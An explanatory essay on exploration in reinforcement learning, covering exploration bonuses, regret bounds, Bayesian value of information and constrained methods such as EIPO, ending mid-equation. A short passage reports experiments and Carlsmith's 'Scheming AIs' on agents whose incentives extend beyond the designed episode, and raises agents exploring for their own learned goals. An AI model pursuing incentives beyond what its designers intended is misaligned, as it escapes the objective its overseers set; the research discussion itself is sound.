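# Can Exploration Be Made Safe When It Costs Reward? Collecting Data for Later Episodes in Online Reinforcement Learning

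## What is across-episode exploration, and why does it need an incentive?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, which can be a video game, a factory floor or a shopping website, and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, along with the next state, and the loop repeats. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

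Many tasks are divided into episodes, each running from a start to a reset (a game of chess, say, or a drive across town). The agent's score for an episode is the sum of the rewards it collected. The task reward is the reward that the designers want maximised, without anything they add to help the agent learn. Some tasks have no natural end. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual practice for these, which is to add up rewards indefinitely, shrinking later rewards progressively with a discount factor below one.

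An agent that starts out ignorant has to collect its own data. Amin and colleagues point out that if it visits only a small part of its environment, it makes poor decisions because it knows too little, and if it concentrates on the parts it has not seen, it gives up reward it could have had now. This is called the exploration-exploitation trade-off. Lost reward in a simulator does no real harm, but in online learning the agent learns while acting in the real setting, so every mistake has real effects. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robots for testing safe learning, gives the example of a factory arm that starts by flailing at random near people because it has not yet learned to assemble anything.

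### Exploring within an episode and across episodes

In an online exchange in 2019 and 2020 with Evan Hubinger, a fellow AI safety researcher, Rohin Shah distinguished two kinds of exploration. Suppose each training episode puts the agent in one of many different environments. Within-episode exploration is what the agent does during an episode to find out which environment it is in, so that it can use that information before the episode ends. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, a program that played the team game Dota 2. Its designers randomised features of the game during training, and the program learned to check how much health Roshan, a powerful monster, had in the current match. The check takes time, but the information can help the program later in the same match.

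Across-episode exploration gathers data in one episode that improves the policy used in later ones. Hubinger's example was a car that crashes to get more data about car crashes. The crash makes that trip go badly, and any benefit comes on later trips, after training has corrected the policy.

The usual training objective counts the benefit to the present match and leaves out the benefit to the later trips. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, write it in its standard form. For an episode of $T$ steps, with reward $r_t$ at step $t$ and discount factor $\gamma$, the policy should maximise

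$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t} r_t\right].$$

The sum includes only rewards from the current episode. A policy-gradient method, a common way to train neural-network policies, runs the current policy, adds up the reward that followed each action within the episode, and makes the action more or less likely based on that total. A look at Roshan that leads to a won fight therefore gets credit. A crash that leads to a hundred better trips by changing the network's weights gets no credit, because those trips belong to other episodes and the calculation treats the weights as fixed when assigning credit.

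In a made-up example, a delivery robot knows a route worth 5 per trip. An untried route has a 0.3 probability of being worth 10 on every trip and is otherwise worth 0 on every trip. Its expected value for a single trip is 3, so a policy scored one trip at a time should avoid it. Over three trips, however, trying the new route once and then keeping the better of the two yields an expected 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × (0 + 5 + 5) = 16, compared with 15 for staying on the known route. Exploring loses 2 in expectation on the first trip and gains 3 over the next two, but the episodic training objective has no term for that later gain.

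Jiang and colleagues put one in. Their system, LaMer, trains a language-model agent on trials of up to three attempts at the same task, and credits an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ with

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)},$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return from that step to the end of the attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole return of a later attempt, $N$ is the number of attempts, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ sets how much the later attempts count. At zero, the credit is the ordinary one. In the delivery example, the untried route becomes worth a try once $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ passes about 0.76; at 0.6, the default in the LaMer experiments, the robot should still stay on the road it knows. LaMer's agent carries what it has found from one attempt to the next as text, a record of earlier attempts plus its written reflections on them, so no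 change of weights has to come between the exploring and the payoff. Exploration across attempts has in effect become exploration within a longer episode. Between one trial and the next, the gap is still there.

Ordinary training sometimes produces agents that give up reward now for more reward in later episodes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a test in which an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating slightly lowers the agent's reward in the current round and raises the reward available in the next. The agent's objective counts only the current round, so it should defect every time, and simple policy-gradient learners did. Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, sometimes learned to cooperate. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*,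 reprints plots in which two of five such agents settled at a cooperation rate of almost 90%. He suggests that an agent that usually cooperates is usually in a round where its earlier cooperation has raised the rewards, so its estimate of the value of cooperating includes rewards that the current act of cooperating did not cause. Population-based training, which trains many copies and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, also produced cooperation, because the copies that had cooperated earlier scored better by the time they were compared.

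None of these agents was collecting data, because cooperating improved the circumstances of the next round, not the policy used in it. But the test does show that an agent's incentives can extend past the point where the designer says an episode ends.

### The usual incentives

Plain episodic training doesn't reliably credit an agent for collecting data that only later episodes will use, so designers have to bring about across-episode exploration in some other way.

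The simplest method is to make some of the actions random. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent takes the action it currently rates best with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it picks uniformly from all the available actions. With ε at 0.1 and four actions, each of the three lower-rated ones comes up 2.5% of the time. The random choices don't depend on what the agent has learned, so it keeps repeating actions it has found to be bad. Amin and colleagues count this as a safety problem, particularly in robotics. Random choices also rarely produce a specific long sequence of lower-rated actions. The chance of taking ten particular ones in a row is about one in 10¹⁶. Boltzmann exploration refines the method by making an action more likely the higher its estimated value. This reduces the number of clearly bad choices but doesn't make the agent any better at completing long sequences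 of lower-rated actions.

An entropy term acts on the policy itself. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions in a state,

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s),$$

and it is zero for a policy that always does the same thing and highest for one that treats all actions alike. Designers add this quantity, times a coefficient β, to the training objective, usually with policy-gradient methods, and training then gives up some task reward for variety. For one choice between an action worth 5 and an action worth 3, with β = 1, the policy that maximises the total takes the worse action about 12% of the time. At β = 0.1 it practically never does. Unlike epsilon-greedy, an entropy term makes an action rarer the more reward it loses, though only after the agent has learned that the loss is there.

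An exploration bonus, also called intrinsic reward, is extra reward for reaching states or outcomes that are new or poorly predicted. One simple form counts visits and gives a smaller bonus each time the agent returns to a state. Counting doesn't work well when nearly every camera image is new, but random network distillation avoids this problem. It uses a target network, whose random weights never change, and a predictor network, which learns to reproduce the target's output on the states the agent has visited. A large prediction error means the agent probably hasn't visited a state before, so the size of the error is used as the bonus. Hubinger mentioned the method because it had set a record on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for requiring a lot of exploration. A bonus of this kind can lead an agent to take a long, deliberate detour, which is useful for exploration but also a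 reason for worry. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which treats safe exploration as one of several practical research problems, warns that a bad policy followed coherently over time may do more harm than random actions.

Hubinger made something of the difference between these methods. With epsilon-greedy, a rule outside the policy does the exploring. If the policy is safe without it, he reasoned, then safety on average comes down to whether the environment tolerates random actions. An entropy term or a bonus leaves no such clean division, because a single learned policy now does both the exploring and the task. Shah was less impressed by the contrast. In all of these methods, he replied, an algorithm that people designed decides what is worth exploring for the sake of later training, and the agent makes no such estimate itself. (Whether a capable agent might one day explore for the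 sake of its own learned goal is a further question, which the two also argued over.)

### What is "safe exploration" supposed to mean?

The sharper disagreement was over the name of the research field. In its announcement, OpenAI hoped for a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having them. Hubinger asked why this would need special research, since an agent that loses reward by crashing should take care anyway. He answered that the agent does take care within an episode, but that designers add an incentive to explore across episodes, which can conflict with the reward of the present episode. On this account, safe exploration research is the attempt to make across-episode exploration less harmful to reward acquisition. It matters most in online learning, where collecting data from a crash means crashing an actual car.

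He also argued against the rival definition, "avoiding accidental mistakes", because nobody can say whose accidents these are. To an engineer outside the system, any unintended failure is an accident, so the definition would cover most of AI safety. A mistake measured against the agent's own goals is a lack of competence, and preventing it is the ordinary work of building capable systems. If mistakes are measured against the training objective, every failure to generalise would count.

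Shah answered that he had been reporting how the machine-learning field uses the term, and that safety researchers should not give it a second meaning. He agreed that the definition makes little sense for powerful AI systems, because it takes the standpoint of an engineer outside the system, but he thought it made a lot of sense for the systems of the time. For example, someone who wants to train a self-driving car without any collisions can use what she knows about collisions to guide the training. He asked Hubinger for a situation that fit one definition but not the other. Hubinger did not give one, saying that "accidental mistake" had too many conflicting meanings to allow a comparison.

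Shah's account of how the term "safe exploration" is used is the more accurate one. The OpenAI announcement describes the problem as agents trying dangerous behaviours that lead to unacceptable errors, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration as minimising undesirable behaviour or harm that arises from the learning process. But the term is used more loosely than his reply implied. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), the technical paper behind Safety Gym, lists several meanings that researchers have given to "safe": never entering states that people have labelled unsafe, always being able to get back from any state the agent visits, avoiding outcomes with high variance, and never letting performance drop during training.

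Two cases meet Shah's request. A car that learned entirely in simulation and no longer explores may skid on the first ice it meets, an accident that involves no across-episode exploration. A delivery robot that tries a slow street to learn how slow it is loses task reward but hurts nobody. The car that crashes to collect data falls under both definitions, and most of the research is about cases like that. Hubinger's definition is more useful for working out what an agent loses by exploring, because it specifies a cause and measures the damage in the same units as the benefit. But it counts harm only if the reward reflects it. OpenAI describes a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable, and crashing to collect data would hardly reduce "reward acquisition" either. Hubinger recognized part of this problem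 and said that when designers impose separate limits on harm, he would generally count those limits as part of the objective.

### If the episodes disappear

Alex Ray, who helped build Safety Gym, doubted that the distinction between within-episode and across-episode exploration would last. He thought, without much confidence, that episode boundaries were permeable and would probably become obsolete, since humans learn well without them. The two kinds of exploration would then merge, and he was happy to call the result safe exploration.

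Hubinger agreed with much of this but drew a different distinction, based on whether the process that trains the policy rewards a given piece of exploration. In every deep reinforcement learning algorithm he knew of, the line between rewarded and unrewarded exploration coincided with the episode boundary, but the distinction would still apply without that boundary. Carlsmith later made the idea more precise. He calls the natural-looking unit that designers pick, such as a chess game or a chat with a user, the "intuitive episode". The "incentivized episode" is the span over which training directly penalises a policy for ignoring consequences. In LaMer, a single attempt is the intuitive episode and the trial of three attempts is the incentivised one. The experiments of Krueger and colleagues give reason not to assume that the two match, so one has to examine the training process, and preferably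 test it.

Even a task that never resets has a limit like this. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward a thousand steps away counts for about 1/23,000 of its value, so a discovery that leads to reward only then gets almost no credit. A discovery that raises reward only through a change in the weights gets no credit under the standard calculation, however soon the change comes. So the distinction still holds despite Ray's objection, though less neatly. Some exploration recovers the reward it gives up within the span that training can credit, and the rest needs an added incentive.

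Another participant in the discussion suggested doing without the distinction altogether. Treat the whole run of episodes as one long decision problem, and judge the learning algorithm by its cumulative regret, the total reward lost while learning compared with acting optimally from the start. Over $K$ episodes,

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{*} - V_k\right),$$

where $V^{*}$ is the expected task reward of the best policy in one episode and $V_k$ that of the policy the agent used in episode $k$. The delivery robot that never tries the new route loses 5 per trip if that route is the good one, which averages out at 1.5 per trip and grows for as long as the robot works. Trying it once loses 5 if the route is bad, an average of 3.5, and then the losses stop. From the third trip on, trying is ahead. Now let the bad case be a crash that scores −1,000 instead of 0. The average loss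 from one try jumps to 703.5, and the robot needs more than 469 trips to make it back. Where catastrophes dominate the total, a learner with low regret has to be a careful one, and safe exploration is then simply good learning in a world that contains very bad outcomes.

Regret is a good standard for grading a learner, but measuring it does not make the agent explore. Regret is a property of the whole sequence of episodes, while ordinary training credits the policy one episode at a time. A designer who wants low regret therefore still has to add something that makes the agent explore across episodes.

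The regret view also requires a penalty for the crash. Ray and colleagues recommend a measure similar to regret, the average safety cost over all of training, but they keep it separate from task reward because nobody can check in advance which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to behave dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A single regret figure still depends on this choice; if the designers of the delivery robot score the crash at −10,000 instead of −1,000, the break-even point moves from 469 trips to 4,669.

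## How much reward does exploration cost, and could the cost be zero?

For tasks where reward is rare, the most popular incentive is probably the exploration bonus. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, give the usual recipe, which adds the bonus to the task reward after multiplying it by a weight that the user picks. With $r_t$ for the task reward at step $t$, $b_t$ for the bonus and $\lambda$ for the weight, the agent maximises

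$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,(r_t + \lambda b_t)\right].$$

An agent that maximises this mixed objective gives up a unit of task reward whenever it can get more than $1/\lambda$ units of bonus in return. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) points out that the same formula also comes from maximising task reward while collecting at least a required amount of bonus. On that reading, $\lambda$ is the most task reward the agent will give up for a unit of exploration. The designer sets $\lambda$ before training and finds out afterwards how much exploration it produced.

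### Two routes

Give the delivery robot of the previous section new numbers. Its known route pays 10 per trip and a new route pays 6, and each trip is one episode. For taking the new route the robot also receives a bonus of $\lambda/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times it has taken that route before. It prefers the new route as long as

$$6 + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{N+1}} > 10, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N+1 < \left(\frac{\lambda}{4}\right)^{2}.$$

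At $\lambda = 20$ the right-hand side is 25, so the robot takes the worse route for 24 episodes and loses 4 units of reward each time, 96 in all. At $\lambda = 40$ it takes the worse route for 99 episodes and loses 396, so doubling the weight roughly quadruples the loss.

Very little of this loss gives the robot new information. The example assumes that the new route gives the same reward every time, so the robot learns from one visit that the route is worth 6. That visit loses 4 in reward. The remaining 23 trips at $\lambda = 20$ lose another 92 and teach the robot nothing. It makes them because the bonus depends on the number of visits, not on whether another visit could change its estimate.

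A second simplification is that the known route has no bonus left. Suppose instead that it carries a bonus by the same formula and the robot has driven it 399 times. At $\lambda = 20$ its bonus is then 1, and the robot returns to the known route after 15 trips on the new one instead of 24. But each further trip on the known route shrinks that route's bonus, so the robot occasionally tries the new route again. The number of bad trips still climbs to 24, though the last one comes only after nearly 59,000 trips on the known route.

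The total loss is roughly $\lambda^2$ divided by the difference in reward between the routes, so the robot loses more in the end when the new route is only slightly worse than the known one. If the new route paid 8, the robot would take it 99 times at $\lambda = 20$ and lose 198. With a terrible route, the robot loses less through repeat visits because it stops after one trip. The danger is in that first trip, which a bonus of 20 makes more likely however bad the route is.

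Actual learners can do worse than the formula. Morere and Ramos observe that an agent's estimate of an action's value still contains the large early bonuses after the bonus itself has shrunk, so agents explore too much and may get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring states. Suppose the robot judges the new route by the average of everything it has received there, bonuses included. At $\lambda = 20$ it then takes the route 86 times and loses 344, more than three times the original figure. Morere and Ramos also object that a shrinking bonus gives the learner a moving target, which raises the amount of data it needs. (Corrected bonuses, the subject of the next section, remove some of this loss.)

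### Bonuses that keep paying

A count bonus at least fades, but a bonus for prediction error may never do so. An outcome can be hard to predict because the agent doesn't have enough data yet or because the outcome is random, in which case more data won't help. Caron and colleagues explain that a prediction-error bonus doesn't distinguish between the two, so the agent can keep collecting it in places it already understands well.

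Suppose a screen beside the new route shows the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, on each trip. The best possible prediction is one half, and its squared error is always 0.25. With that error as the bonus and $\lambda = 20$, the robot earns an extra 5 per trip, which is more than the 4 it loses by taking the worse route, so it never goes back. After 1,000 trips it has lost 4,000 in reward, compared with 96 under the count bonus. With $\lambda$ below 16, the bonus would be too small to keep the robot on the worse route, but to choose such a value on purpose, a designer would have to know both the size of the noise and the difference in reward between the routes.

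Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that keeps watching television static because every frame surprises it. Counting does not help if the agent counts exact images, since each frame of static is a new image with a count $N$ of zero. More training does not help either, because a lasting bonus changes the task, and a policy can be optimal for the changed task but poor at the original one.

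Information gain is an attempt to pay for the first kind of unpredictability only. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts about the environment, $D$ for the data so far and $Y$ for the next observation. The bonus is the expected drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs,

$$\mathrm{IG} = H[p(\theta\mid D)] - H[p(\theta\mid Y, D)],$$

where the second term averages over what $Y$ might turn out to be. An agent with no idea how the coin on the screen is weighted can expect about 0.28 bits of information about the weighting from the first toss. After 100 tosses that split evenly, the next toss is worth about 0.007 bits, although it is exactly as hard to predict as before. If the robot received this bonus at $\lambda = 20$, the screen would hold it for a single trip.

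Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses of this type go to zero as the agent becomes certain of how its environment works. Large systems have to approximate the agent's beliefs about its environment, for example with an ensemble of separately trained networks, so in practice how reliably the bonuses fade depends on how good the approximation is.

### Do bonuses lead to useful data?

Even a bonus that fades can lead the agent to collect the wrong data. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) sets aside whether training succeeds. It works out which policies exactly maximise various bonuses, then examines what an agent would learn by following them.

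Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects, it finds out whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then goes dark. If it plays, the display stays on, and each button press produces random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm either way. Inspection is the better choice for learning because an agent that inspected can use the known rule to generate display output like what it missed, whereas an agent that played can't tell, however long the alarm has been silent, whether it will ring later or never.

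One bonus they examined was $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, as in the two-route example, where $N$ counts how often the agent has seen a given output. Over every horizon of 64 steps or more, all the policies that maximise this bonus skip the inspection. After an inspection the agent sees almost nothing but zeros, so the bonus soon becomes small, while the active display keeps producing varied outputs. Bonuses for surprising observations also lead the agent to skip the inspection at every discount factor, and so does a bonus for empowerment, which measures how much influence the agent has over what it observes next. Caron and colleagues cite an earlier result that treats a count bonus as a form of information gain for an agent that models how often each observation occurs. In the alarm example that is the wrong thing to model, because the frequencies of the display's outputs are unrelated to the alarm.

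Information gain does better, favouring inspection for every finite horizon and every discount factor below one. The exception is the undiscounted total over an infinite run, which is two bits for every policy and so gives no reason to inspect. Viteri and colleagues prove that if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent considers each one possible from the start, even this infinite total is always higher for a strictly more informative policy. Some closely related bonuses lack this property. Two that are based on the size of each change in belief can favour learning three facts one after another over learning four at once, because several small changes can produce a larger total bonus than a single large one.

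This study shows that an agent can follow a bonus perfectly and still collect less information than another policy would have. It doesn't measure how much reward is lost, because it involved no agent training and no task reward.

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents with six network designs, most of which had some form of memory. They paired each design with one of two exploration bonuses or none, and ran each combination ten times in three small environments. In one of these, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid by probing, and a wrong step sends it back. When the environment gave a reward only for reaching the end, a bonus named E3B, which rewards observations unlike those earlier in the same episode, raised the success rate of one memory design, RetNet, from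 16% to 56%. An older design, the LSTM, went from 14% to 17%, which suggests that the bonus helps little when a network cannot remember the path it finds.

The researchers then changed only the task reward. When they gave a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, the RetNet agents reached 75% without a bonus and 61% with E3B. The task reward was already guiding them, and the bonus interfered. In another environment, the agent watches a fixed sequence of symbols and has to repeat it backwards, so it has nothing to search for. Neither bonus changed success there by more than 8 percentage points.

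Penalising mistakes to make exploration safer can stop an agent from learning the task. In another variant, Malegaonkar and colleagues subtracted 1/128 from the agent's reward for each step off the path, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Without an exploration bonus, every network design had a final success rate of zero. An agent that has not yet found the end of the path receives the penalty immediately but rarely gets the reward, so it can settle into a policy that avoids both. With the E3B bonus, the RetNet agents recovered to a 55% success rate.

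All these success rates come from testing policies late in training with the random choices switched off, so they don't include the reward the agents lost while learning.

### The least that learning can cost

Theorists study those two quantities separately, usually in the multi-armed bandit, the simplest setting in which exploring competes with collecting reward. A learner faces $K$ actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and each arm has an unknown average reward. In every round the learner picks one arm and observes its reward. An action affects later rounds only through what the learner learns from it. The delivery robot choosing between two routes faces a two-armed bandit.

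Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, write the expected cumulative regret after $n$ rounds as

$$\bar R_n = \sum_{i} \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[T_i(n)],$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the average reward of the best arm and that of arm $i$, and $T_i(n)$ is the number of times the learner has tried arm $i$. So the whole cost of exploration is the number of tries of each worse arm, times how much worse it is. It is zero only if the learner never tries a worse arm.

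That can happen by luck. A learner that always pulls the first lever has no regret if the first lever is the best, and loses the full gap in every round if it is not. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 what follows once a learner has to do well in both cases. In the version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give, every reward is 0 or 1. The assumption is that, whatever the arms' averages are, the learner's expected number of tries of each worse arm grows more slowly than $n^a$ for every $a > 0$. Then, for every set of arms and every constant smaller than the $c$ below, the regret eventually stays above that constant times $\ln n$:

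$$c = \sum_{\text{worse arms } i} \frac{\mu^*-\mu_i}{d_i}, \qquad d_i = (1-\mu_i)\ln\frac{1-\mu_i}{1-\mu^*} + \mu_i\ln\frac{\mu_i}{\mu^*},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average reward of arm $i$ and $\mu^*$ that of the best arm. The number $d_i$ is small when arm $i$ is hard to tell apart from the best one. For arms with averages 0.6 and 0.5 it is about 0.020, so in the long run the regret has to grow at least as fast as $4.9 \ln n$.

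The proof compares two worlds. The second arm averages 0.5 in one world and slightly more than 0.6 in the other, where it is the best choice. A learner that has tried this arm only a few times cannot tell which world it is in. If it neglects the arm anyway, it does well in the 0.5 world but badly in the other, which the assumption rules out. It therefore has to try the arm often enough to tell the worlds apart. Because a mistake loses more reward the longer it lasts, the required number of tries keeps rising, though more and more slowly.

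So the cost cannot be zero for a learner that has to cope with whatever it finds. It can be very small, though. At a million rounds $4.9 \ln n$ is about 68, while the better arm pays about 600,000 over the same period. Known algorithms achieve this logarithmic growth. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, picks the arm with the highest sum of average reward so far and a margin that shrinks as the learner tries the arm more often,

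$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{T_i}},$$

with $\alpha$ a constant. The margin resembles a count bonus, but there are two differences. It contains the factor $\ln t$, so a neglected arm slowly becomes attractive again. And it plays a part only at the moment of choice, a contrast that Morere and Ramos draw with bonuses added to the reward. The averages contain real rewards and nothing else, so no old bonus lingers in them.

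Random exploration at a fixed rate makes regret grow linearly. Suppose two arms differ in mean reward by 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. An epsilon-greedy learner that has already found the better arm still picks the worse one in 5% of rounds, losing an average of 0.005 per round, or 5,000 over a million rounds. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that lowering $\varepsilon$ in proportion to $1/t$ makes regret grow only logarithmically, but the schedule requires a good lower estimate of the gap between the best arm and the next, which is part of what the learner is trying to find out.

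### Cheap exploration and the final recommendation

Cumulative regret is the right measure only if the losses along the way matter. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compare two kinds of product test. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the test subjects are patients, so each wrong choice can do serious harm. A company testing several skin cream formulas can finish before it sells anything, so what matters is the quality of the formula it finally picks.

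For the second case they use simple regret, the average reward of the best arm minus that of the arm $J_n$ that the learner recommends after $n$ rounds:

$$r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}.$$

One might hope for a learner that is excellent on both measures. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz proved that there is a limit to this. Take any forecaster, meaning any rule for choosing which arms to try together with any rule for the final recommendation, and any function $\varepsilon(n)$. Suppose that for all Bernoulli distributions of the rewards (each reward is 0 or 1) there is a constant $C \ge 0$ with $\mathbb{E}R_n \le C\,\varepsilon(n)$, where $R_n$ is the cumulative regret. Then for every set of $K \ge 3$ Bernoulli distributions whose averages are all distinct and all different from 1, there are a constant $D \ge 0$ and an ordering of the distributions among the arms such that

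$$\mathbb{E}r_n \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

with $\Delta$ the gap between the best arm and the second best.

The smaller the upper bound on cumulative regret, the higher this lower bound on simple regret. For a rule like UCB, $\varepsilon(n)$ is $\ln n$ and the lower bound falls only as a power of $n$. A forecaster that tries all arms equally often has much higher cumulative regret, but its simple regret falls exponentially. The lower bound can hold only for some orderings of the arms, because a forecaster that always recommends the first arm has zero simple regret whenever that arm is best.

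The proof relies on the chance that the best arm may, by bad luck, return only zeros every time the forecaster tries it. The fewer the tries, the more likely this is. A forecaster that guarantees low cumulative regret has to stop trying an arm quickly if it has returned only zeros, since in most such cases the arm really is bad. When the arm is actually the best one, the forecaster therefore stops trying it before collecting the data that would correct the error.

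Two arms with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 illustrate the mechanism, although the theorem needs at least three arms. Suppose the learner has 1,000 episodes. If it splits them evenly, it tries the worse arm 500 times and loses 50 reward. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded numbers is likely to stray, then bounds the chance that the learner ranks the arms wrongly at $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. If it tries the worse arm only 20 times, it loses only 2 reward, but the bound rises to about 68%. The actual chances are lower, roughly 0.07% and 19% by a normal approximation.

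The uneven split saves 48 units of reward but ranks the arms less reliably, and a wrong ranking loses 0.1 each time someone uses the recommended arm. On the approximate figures, the even split earns more reward overall once the recommended arm has been used more than about 2,600 times without further learning. The uneven split's saving also depends on luck, because the learner does not know in advance which arm to restrict to 20 trials. If it restricts the better one, it loses 98 units.

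The conflict is milder than the theorem may suggest. If a forecaster recommends each arm with a probability equal to its share of the trials, its expected simple regret is exactly its expected cumulative regret divided by $n$. So a learner with low cumulative regret still reaches a good recommendation, but later than it could have. Bubeck and colleagues add that their result is about large $n$. In their simulations with 20 arms, UCB-based exploration did better than an even split at moderate numbers of rounds, because the even split wasted most of its trials on obviously bad arms.

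### When is information worth its price?

Both kinds of regret compare the learner with someone who knew the best arm from the start. A different comparison is with what the learner itself can reasonably expect to gain. The value of information is the expected gain in future reward from knowing something before acting:

$$\mathrm{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U\mid a, X]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U\mid a],$$

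where $X$ is the unknown fact, $a$ the action and $U$ the reward that follows. If no possible answer would change the choice of action, the value is zero.

With its original numbers, the delivery robot has a known route worth 5 and an untried one with a 0.3 chance of being worth 10. If the robot knew in advance which route was better, it could expect $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 5 = 6.5$ per trip, so the knowledge is worth 1.5 per trip. Knowledge from a map or an honest neighbour would still be worth that much if the bad outcome were a crash that scores −1,000, but the expected reward lost by trying the route would rise from 2 to 702.

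A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each way the world might be and updates these probabilities as data come in. It can do this calculation for its whole future. Caron and colleagues describe the formal version, in which the agent's beliefs are part of the state, so the agent plans for changes in its beliefs as it does for changes in its position. Such an agent needs no bonus. A bonus is cruder because $\lambda b_t$ doesn't depend on how many episodes remain or whether the answer would make any difference.

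Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through a small example in which such an agent explores and then stops. Of its two actions, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives 0 before some step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent does not know $i$. It assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each integer $i \ge 0$. The discount factor is 0.9, and the paper scales values so that a reward of 1 at every step has value 1.

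An agent that never tries action 1 gets 0.5. Suppose it tries action 1 once, at step 0, and stays with it if it pays. With probability 1/4 it does pay, and the value is 1. Otherwise the agent loses one step's reward and returns to action 0, which leaves $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The total is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875,$$

which beats 0.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early on.

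Later it does not. Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every $i$ up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Another try now has a value of at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

even on the generous assumption that the agent gets full reward at every step in all the remaining cases. Action 0 is worth 0.5, so the agent stays with it. Since it learns nothing about action 1 while it takes action 0, its beliefs do not change, and it never tries again. Cohen and colleagues picked step 100 for convenience. The same sum rules out another try after any failure from step 9 onwards.

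The agent may therefore never find the best policy. If action 1 starts giving the higher reward at step 150, an agent that gave up at step 100 will forever earn half of what it could. Giving up was still consistent with its initial beliefs, which assigned a probability of only 1 in 204 to the reward starting after step 100. The stopping point depends heavily on how much the agent discounts future reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the calculation rules out another try only after a failure later than step 98.

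The result of Lai and Robbins doesn't apply to this agent, because it assumes a learner that does well in every world. This agent does well on average over the worlds it considers likely, but its loss grows without limit in some unlikely ones. A learner that must do well in every world can never permanently stop trying the alternatives. Those trials do little harm in a bandit, where each one loses at most the gap between two arms, but they are much more dangerous when one of them can destroy the learner.

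## Can the bonus be designed so that the agent still ends up doing the task?

The delivery robot beside the coin-toss screen lost 4 units of task reward on every trip because its bonus of 5 never faded. Preventing that kind of loss is a more modest aim than exploring with little loss of reward. The agent may lose reward while it learns, but it should finish with a policy that is good at the task. Designers can try to achieve this by tuning the bonus weight, but the best weight differs between tasks and may change during training, so researchers have looked for a rule to replace the tuning.

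### A weight that adjusts itself

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, begin with a condition that the final policy should meet. Write $J_E(\pi)$ for the expected task reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_{E+I}(\pi)$ for its expected task reward plus bonus. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), aims at

$$\max_{\pi} J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi').$$

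The exploring policy may collect any amount of bonus as long as it earns as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. Under a strict reading of this constraint, the bonus has very little effect, since it only influences the choice among policies that already earn the maximum task reward. The exploration comes from the way EIPO approaches the constraint.

Nobody knows the maximum in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward only and uses it as the comparison. It then puts a price on falling short. The exploring policy maximises

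$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big((1+\alpha)\,r_t + b_t\big)\right],$$

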